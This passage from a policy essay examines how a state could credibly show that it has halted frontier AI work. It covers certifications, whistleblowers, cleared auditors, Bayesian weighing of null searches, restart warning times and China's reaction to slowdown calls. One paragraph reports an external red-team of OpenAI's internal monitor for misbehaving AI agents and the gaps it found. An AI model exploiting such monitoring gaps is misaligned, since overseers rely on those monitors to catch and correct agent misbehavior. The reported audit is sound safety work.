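A public statute could set out the compute limit, the forbidden work and the penalties. Given what happened with Total Information Awareness, it should also say that no classified annex may permit anything the public text forbids. Congress could still pass an exception later, but the statute could require Congress to disclose that the exception exists, even if the details stay secret.

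Named officials could sign dated certificates every six months. American company executives already certify financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. For example, the head of each data center could certify its number of chips, and the budget director could certify the spending. Each certificate should also describe how the signer checked. In 1970 Helms could have sincerely certified that the CIA had no toxins left, but he would have had more trouble certifying that someone had searched the storerooms.

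Officials sometimes lie in public without being punished. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not correct it in public without revealing secrets. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the collection three months later. Clapper apologized but was never charged. The threat of prosecution for signing a false certificate would deter more officials if an independent prosecutor could bring the case.

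Staff also need a safe way to report violations. Under current US law, an intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who decides whether it is credible and sends it through the agency's head to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general told the congressional committees that a complaint existed, and they received it about two weeks later. It reached them only because the inspector general was willing to challenge his superiors, and Trump dismissed him the following April.

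Hastings-Woodhouse recommends stronger whistleblower protection for staff of a government AI project. An existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger". Hastings-Woodhouse would extend this protection to anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. For a halt, the law could protect anyone who reports a reasonable belief that forbidden work is continuing. An electrician who noticed a supposedly sealed hall drawing full power could then report it without proving what the computers were doing.

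### Auditors who publish their conclusions

Outside auditors with security clearances could examine the secret evidence and tell the public their conclusions. No auditor has done this for a state's AI halt, but METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried something similar at two companies in 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for this work, although the companies give it access and free use of their models.

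METR investigated how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

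Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and reveal whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

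A reader can conclude that people with unusual access and no fee at stake believed the speed had roughly doubled, but can't check their reasoning or tell whether other experts would agree. This matters because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

METR's conclusions about Anthropic are more credible because METR is willing to disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

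Access to secret documents also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." Privately, it gave a best estimate just under 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. Cleared auditors could make the same comparison for a halt, checking that the government expressed no more confidence in its public certificates than in its secret records.

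The exercise at OpenAI was narrower but went deeper into the company's systems. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of testing the monitor that watches OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehavior. Rein works for METR and Kaufman for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They could read the company's code, the monitor's settings and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several weaknesses and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff.

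OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The exercise covered the monitoring system only as it existed on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding that system. It showed that the monitoring had gaps at that time and that outsiders with enough access could find them, but it did not establish whether the same gaps exist now. An auditor of a halt would similarly need to date every finding and return to check the repairs.

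Neither review tested whether a company was hiding a whole project. Both companies had invited the auditors, and METR has acknowledged that the practices it used in a 2025 pilot would not have withstood a developer trying to manipulate the review. A cheating government would try harder to deceive auditors than any company has had reason to. Auditors there would need the right to choose which sites they visit and to question people without a supervisor present.

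Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Besides financial pressure, a state's auditors would face the risk that the government could revoke their clearances or prosecute them for revealing secrets. The statute could therefore give them fixed terms and let the opposition appoint half of them. The government could remove secret details from their report but not change its conclusion, and the auditors could always disclose how much it had removed. They would also need good security. METR's *Updates* describes two 2026 incidents in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

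Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is wary of relying on experts' private judgment at all. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, so outsiders need to see the evidence to develop standards. This objection is strong for a question like how fast AI is accelerating research, because informed people can disagree about what the same data show. It is weaker for whether 800,000 chips are under seal, because competent auditors should all get the same answer. The state could therefore ask the public to trust a conclusion about its chips without seeing the evidence, but it should publish more of the evidence behind any claim that it has stopped research on algorithms.

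### What a rival can learn from domestic checks

A rival state can't attend closed briefings, but it can see which legislators defend the halt afterward. Support from opposition leaders who have seen the secret records would be evidence of the halt, because they would be risking their reputations to help a government they want to replace. Even their silence would be slightly informative. An American legislator who discovered a violation could also reveal it in Congress without being prosecuted. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for this, though the Senate could still have disciplined him.

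The rival should give these checks less weight if only a dozen people know about the program, if one party controls both the government and the committees, or if the president has just dismissed the inspector general. It should also consider whether the overseers want the program to stay stopped. Total Information Awareness continued with the approval of the legislators who wrote the annex. A committee that hoped to stay ahead of the rival might likewise protect a hidden cluster it learned about. Domestic oversight mainly catches officials who defy their overseers, so it is weak evidence against a violation that both parties support.

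Other states can also interpret a scandal in two ways. In 1975 a suspicious Soviet official could have taken the shellfish toxin as proof that the Americans had cheated all along. A more generous official might have noticed that the CIA had reported itself, that the quantity was tiny, and that senators had questioned the agency's director about it in public. But the disclosure had taken five years, and a cheating state could do a great deal with 100,000 chips in that time.

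## How a rival should weigh the evidence and watch for a restart

Suppose the rival has the declaration, a year of satellite images, meter readings from sealed halls, and assurances from an opposition leader who has seen the secret records. None of this proves that the 100,000 suspected chips don't exist. The rival still has to judge how likely it is that they exist and decide whether to slow its own program.

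### Updating on a search that finds nothing

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should change the rival's mind. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the state has a hidden project, divided by the probability of seeing it if the state has none. To use it, the rival converts its starting probability into odds, so that 50% becomes 1 and 80% becomes 4:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

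probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Suppose the rival starts with a 50% probability that a hidden cluster exists, or odds of 1 to 1. It searches satellite images in a way that would find such a cluster 70% of the time, and finds nothing. That result had a 30% chance if the cluster exists and a 100% chance if it doesn't, so the odds fall to 0.3 and the probability to about 23%. The rival then questions chip suppliers, which has an independent 50% chance of exposing a cluster if there is one, and again finds nothing. The odds halve to 0.15, and the probability falls to about 13%.

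| Starting probability | After the satellite search | After both searches |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 4% |
| 50% | 23% | 13% |
| 80% | 55% | 38% |

Two ministers could agree on how good both searches were, and one could still think a hidden cluster is about ten times as likely as the other minister does.

The same arithmetic applies to gestures. A speech that a cheat would give as readily as an honest state has a ratio of 1 and should not change the rival's estimate. A sacrifice that 80% of honest states and 40% of cheats would make has a ratio of 0.5, the same as questioning the suppliers. JISS, an Israeli security think tank, similarly recommends that analysts judging an adversary's plans give most weight to acts that limit what the adversary can do later, then to agreement between independent indicators, and least to speeches and diplomatic theater.

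### Blind spots, deception and false alarms

The 13% figure is right only if the two searches fail for unrelated reasons. But a cluster at a naval base with its own reactor might be hidden from satellites and also have a supplier that nobody can question. Suppose a cheating state has a 20% chance of picking a hiding place that defeats both methods, while each method's overall success rate stays the same. The two searches would then both miss a real cluster about 24% of the time instead of 15%, and the rival should put the probability that a hidden cluster exists at 19%. Even a hundred more searches with the same blind spot could not bring that probability below about 17%.

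Deception weakens the evidence further. If the 70% comes from tests on data centers whose owners weren't hiding them, it is too high for a state that has studied the rival's methods. If the search would find such a state's cluster only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to 44%. A cheating state might also let the rival find a small, unimportant site in the hope that the rival would stop looking.

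So far, the searches have produced no false alarms. Suppose a third search has a 70% chance of detecting a real cluster but also a 10% chance of mistaking a smelter or a codebreaking center for one. An alarm would then have a ratio of 7 and raise the rival's estimate from 13% back to 51%. With a 1% false alarm rate, the same alarm would raise it to 91%. The rival therefore needs to know how often its methods are wrong about honest states, which is difficult to test. It should also ask who supplied the evidence, since a third country that wanted the halt to fail could plant some, much as the FBI's double agent misled Moscow.

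### What each mistake would cost

The rival can make two mistakes. It can trust a cheat, or it can reject an honest halt and continue a race that it could have left. If *p* is the probability of a hidden project, it should accept the halt when:

*p* × cost of trusting a cheat < (1 − *p*) × cost of rejecting an honest halt

Jervis (1968) reasons the same way in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, a paper on how governments misread each other. He thought that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, but that correcting for this would not necessarily help them, because they might judge the expected loss from an unnecessary arms race to be smaller than that from mistaking an enemy for a friend.

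Both losses depend on how far behind the rival is. Suppose a 12-month lead would let the halting state dictate terms and that, if it cheats, its hidden cluster advances at half the normal pace. A rival that stops work and discovers the cluster after six months will have fallen three months further behind. The losses below are in arbitrary units.

| Rival's distance behind | Distance after six months of cheating | Cost of trusting a cheat | Cost of rejecting an honest halt | Accept if *p* is below |
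|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 months | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 months | 13 months | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| 24 months | 27 months | 60 | 40 | 40% |

A rival two months behind could recover from being deceived, but one ten months behind could not, because the deception would extend the other state's lead past the 12-month line. A rival 24 months behind would lose anyway if the contest continued, so being cheated would hurt it less, and an honest halt may be its only chance to catch up. If the chance of cheating is 50%, all three should reject the halt. After two clean searches lower that chance to 13%, the nearest and most distant rivals should accept it, but the middle one still should not. These thresholds would change if the rivals stood to lose different amounts, but a rival close to a dangerous gap will generally need the most evidence.

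Real governments would struggle to place themselves in this table. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, projects that in 2030 the United States could have anywhere from 3 to 17 times the computing capacity available to Chinese firms, depending on American policy and how fast China's own chip production grows. Yet the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models was 2.7%, according to a Stanford report cited in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. A Chinese official could cite the computing projection to argue that China was dangerously far behind, or the performance gap to argue that it was nearly level.

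### How governments misread evidence

People don't usually update their beliefs as neatly as the formula implies. Jervis concluded that decision-makers tend to fit new information, especially when it is ambiguous, into the theories they already hold. He describes an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman in which people took longer to recognize playing cards whose suit and color didn't match, and sometimes saw them as ordinary cards.

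Jervis did not think this was always irrational, because evidence about intentions is nearly always ambiguous and other states do try to deceive. In the 1930s, Winston Churchill was no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain. Both men fitted each Nazi action into what they already believed, and Churchill's beliefs turned out to be right.

Governments also tend to see other states as more coordinated than they are. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa provoked each other while their governments were trying to settle the dispute, and each government assumed that the other's agents were following orders. If an engineer ran a forbidden training job without permission during a halt, a rival could likewise assume that the state had ordered it. People who have spent months drafting a message also tend to think its meaning is obvious. The officials who argued over "16-bit operations"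 in the invented state's declaration might not realize that a foreign minister could read the phrase as a loophole.

Yarhi-Milo studied which signals leaders and intelligence agencies notice, examining more than 30,000 archival documents for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). One of its three cases is the American reaction to Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1987 and 1988, Gorbachev accepted larger missile cuts than the United States did, began withdrawing from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. President Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, concluded by mid-1988 that Soviet aims had changed. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former defense secretary, wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs. The intelligence agencies looked mainly at Soviet weapons and did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until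 mid-1989.

Reagan was also persuaded by his personal impression of Gorbachev from four summits, a kind of evidence that theorists would consider easy to fake. Chamberlain relied on the same kind of evidence in September 1938, when he met Hitler and concluded that "here was a man who could be relied upon".

The study covers which evidence people used, not whether they judged the other side correctly, and its three cases can't show how common each habit is. But the cases suggest that a halting state would face two audiences in the rival's capital. The analysts would count chips, while the leader might care more about what the halting state's leader was like in private. The formula works for observers who start with different probabilities, but not for someone like Weinberger, whose estimate no sacrifice seemed able to change.

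The rival could partly protect itself by having its analysts write down, before each search, how likely each result would be if the other state were honest and if it were cheating. A minister who can't name any result that would lower the estimated chance of cheating is not using the search to decide.

### China's response to calls for a slowdown

China's reaction to an American proposal in September 2026 shows how a call for restraint can look like strategy to a rival. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the leading AI companies must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the idea. But in the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese firms from using data centers abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).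 China's commerce ministry called this further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". A foreign ministry spokesperson criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, gives the fullest version of the Chinese argument. It compares the companies' words with their actions. Anthropic had recently agreed to buy computing worth $35 billion from one supplier and $45 billion from another, and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. It was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and the essay appeared the day after those plans became public. OpenAI had released a new flagship model that month. Analysts told the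 paper that heavier testing and audit rules would hurt smaller competitors more than the leaders. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert quoted in the article, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

Some Chinese critics accept that the danger is real. In an interview for *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University worried that American rivalry with China was pushing safety aside and making common rules harder to build. But he said governance should not be used to lock in one country's lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in the ABC News report what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

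Much of this reasoning is sound. No company had yet given anything up, so the essay was only talk. Amodei wanted American firms to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China, so a Chinese reader could reasonably see that his proposal would benefit the United States. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, also accused the companies of seeking rules that suited them.

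The evidence is weaker for the further claim that the safety concerns were a pretext. Someone who feared both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead would have asked for the same chip controls as someone who cared only about the lead, so the request has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The American side was not coordinated either. President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown that weekend, and the speaker of the House ruled out a moratorium. The experts in Qi's article said that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China, and both camps openly said they wanted to stay ahead. But neither a call to slow down nor a refusal can be strong evidence of containment if both count as proof of it.

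Zhang (*How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026) thinks Chinese observers tend to underestimate how sincerely many Americans hold these beliefs. When Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese acquaintance who reads AI papers and works closely with researchers, the acquaintance found it too simple to be true and asked, "Then … nothing else?"

Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think China's position probably reflects current rivalry and could soften if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the meantime, a state that wants its halt to look like restraint should avoid announcing it alongside demands that would weaken its rival. If it must make such demands, it should expect to need stronger evidence.

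### How quickly the work could resume

A rival that accepts that the program has stopped must still watch for a restart. How long a restart would take depends mostly on what the state has done with its chips. In the table, the invented state wants to finish a run of 10²⁷ operations, which takes its million chips 29 days. The times for getting the chips running again are rough assumptions.

| What happened to the chips | Restart time | Time to finish the run | What the state gives up |
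|---|---|---|---|
| Left idle | Hours | About 29 days | Only the work it would have done |
| Sealed, with cameras | About a week | About 36 days | The same, and the ability to restart unseen |
| Shipped to another country | Six months or more, if the host agrees | At least seven months | A quick response if the rival cheats or a war starts |

Seals add only a week, but they give the rival much more time to react:

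warning = restart time + training time − time until the rival notices

If the rival visits idle chips once a month, the state could finish the run between visits without any warning. A camera that exposed a broken seal within a day would give the rival 35 days' warning. The warning is useful only if it gives the rival enough time to restart its own program. A rival that needs 60 days should therefore not rely on seals alone.

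Shipping chips abroad provides the most warning, but it is the hardest step to reverse. An honest state that had done so could not respond quickly if the rival or a third country broke the halt. A state could send 900,000 chips abroad and keep 100,000 for hospitals and ministries. The same training run would then take 290 days on the chips at home, as long as the host didn't let the state train on the others remotely. A cautious government might use the first month to seal everything it doesn't need, and ship chips in batches as the rival takes matching steps.

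People affect restart time too. If the research teams have scattered to universities and other companies, reassembling them could take longer than reconnecting the servers.

### Signs that work has resumed

Some signs of a restart would appear at the declared sites, such as a camera that stops transmitting, a rise in power use that matches the pattern of AI training, or a delayed inspection. Elsewhere, the state might order high-bandwidth memory or reserve a power plant's output, and the program's former staff might leave their new jobs within weeks of each other. Legislators who had defended the halt might stop mentioning it.

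Each sign has innocent explanations, and a rival that watches many signs will often see at least one. If it follows ten signs and each has a 5% chance of appearing in any month for innocent reasons, at least one will appear in 40% of months. Three or more would appear in only about 1% of months. If each sign had a 50% chance of appearing during a real restart, three or more would appear 95% of the time. The rival could therefore ask questions about a single sign and save formal accusations for several at once. This calculation again assumes that the signs are independent, but a power failure could disable the cameras, disturb the meters and delay the inspectors on the same day.

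### Investigating an accusation

Two older disputes show what can go wrong. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, a location where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited that type of radar. The Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation until 1989. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and found unfinished, mostly empty tunnels. The suspicion about that site was apparently wrong, but in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium elsewhere, and it later turned out that North Korea did have an enrichment program.

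An AI agreement could set deadlines in advance to avoid such delays:

1. The rival privately describes what it saw, with enough detail for an answer but without revealing its source.
2. The state stops moving hardware at the site within a day, and the rival's satellites watch the roads.
3. Within a week, the state explains the evidence and opens any sealed records that the rival picks.
4. If doubt remains, inspectors visit within two weeks to check one agreed fact, such as the site's power supply.
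5. A joint technical panel reports that it has confirmed the breach, found an innocent explanation, or failed to settle the matter.

The rival should keep the accusation private until the panel reports, because a government that has accused another in public will find it embarrassing to accept an innocent explanation. The agreement could also limit each side to a few accusations a year, so that neither uses them to gain access to the other's military bases. If the panel can't settle the matter, the rival shouldn't treat that as proof either way, but it can update its estimate and ask for extra monitoring.

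### Announcing a resumption honestly

An honest state may later have good reasons to resume. The invented state has promised 90 days' notice, and the run would take 29 days, so the rival would have about four months before a new model was finished. When the state gives notice, it should say which work will resume, at which sites, with how much computation and why. Inspectors should be present when staff break the seals, and the state could begin with a small run that the inspectors can monitor. The state should also tell the rival what would persuade it not to resume. If it is resuming because it suspects the rival of cheating, the 90 days are a last chance to investigate that suspicion.

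An AI agreement should require a state that suspends or cancels its notice of withdrawal to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it was due to take effect. When it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

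A state may want a shorter period for emergencies, such as a confirmed breach by the rival. But if the state alone decides what counts as an emergency, the 90-day period constrains it very little.

### The case that no evidence would be enough

Some people doubt that any of this could work between great powers. Responding in June 2026 to an Anthropic proposal for building the means to pause, the Internet Governance Project (IGP) argued that the major powers would not trust each other enough to stop, would not want foreigners inspecting their most advanced software and hardware, and would each have a strong incentive to defect. Even if others could reliably detect a breach, it said, they could not force a large state to comply, and trying to would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide. When IGP earlier tried to help create a neutral body to identify who was behind cyberattacks,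 it found that people knew what to build but could not get rival states to commit to it.

The arithmetic strengthens this case. If the searches share a blind spot, the rival can't get the probability that a secret program is still running below 17%, however hard it looks, and the rival ten months behind needs 10%. In that case, the evidence can't satisfy the government that would lose most from being deceived. Better algorithms also keep shrinking the cluster it has to find. And Iraq disarmed but still failed to persuade a government that didn't want to be persuaded.

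A rival doesn't need certainty to behave differently. Patell and Guest make this point about preventive war, and it also holds for accepting a halt. With the blind spot, the two searches lower the probability of cheating from 50% to 19%, which is low enough for the rivals two months and 24 months behind to accept the halt. The rival in the middle could continue some research of its own as a precaution. If that cut its loss from trusting a cheat from 180 to 60, it could accept the halt at any probability below 25%, ignoring the expense of the precaution.

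Enforcement may matter less than IGP suggests, because each side can punish the other by resuming its own program. No outside power enforced the INF Treaty, yet the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. But missiles are easier to count than chips, and a few extra missiles would not have decided the Cold War.

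This reply fails if a hidden project could win a decisive advantage before the rival noticed it, because resuming would then come too late to punish it. It works best when the halt begins early, while training a dangerous model on the hidden chips would still take many months and the rival is close enough to catch up.
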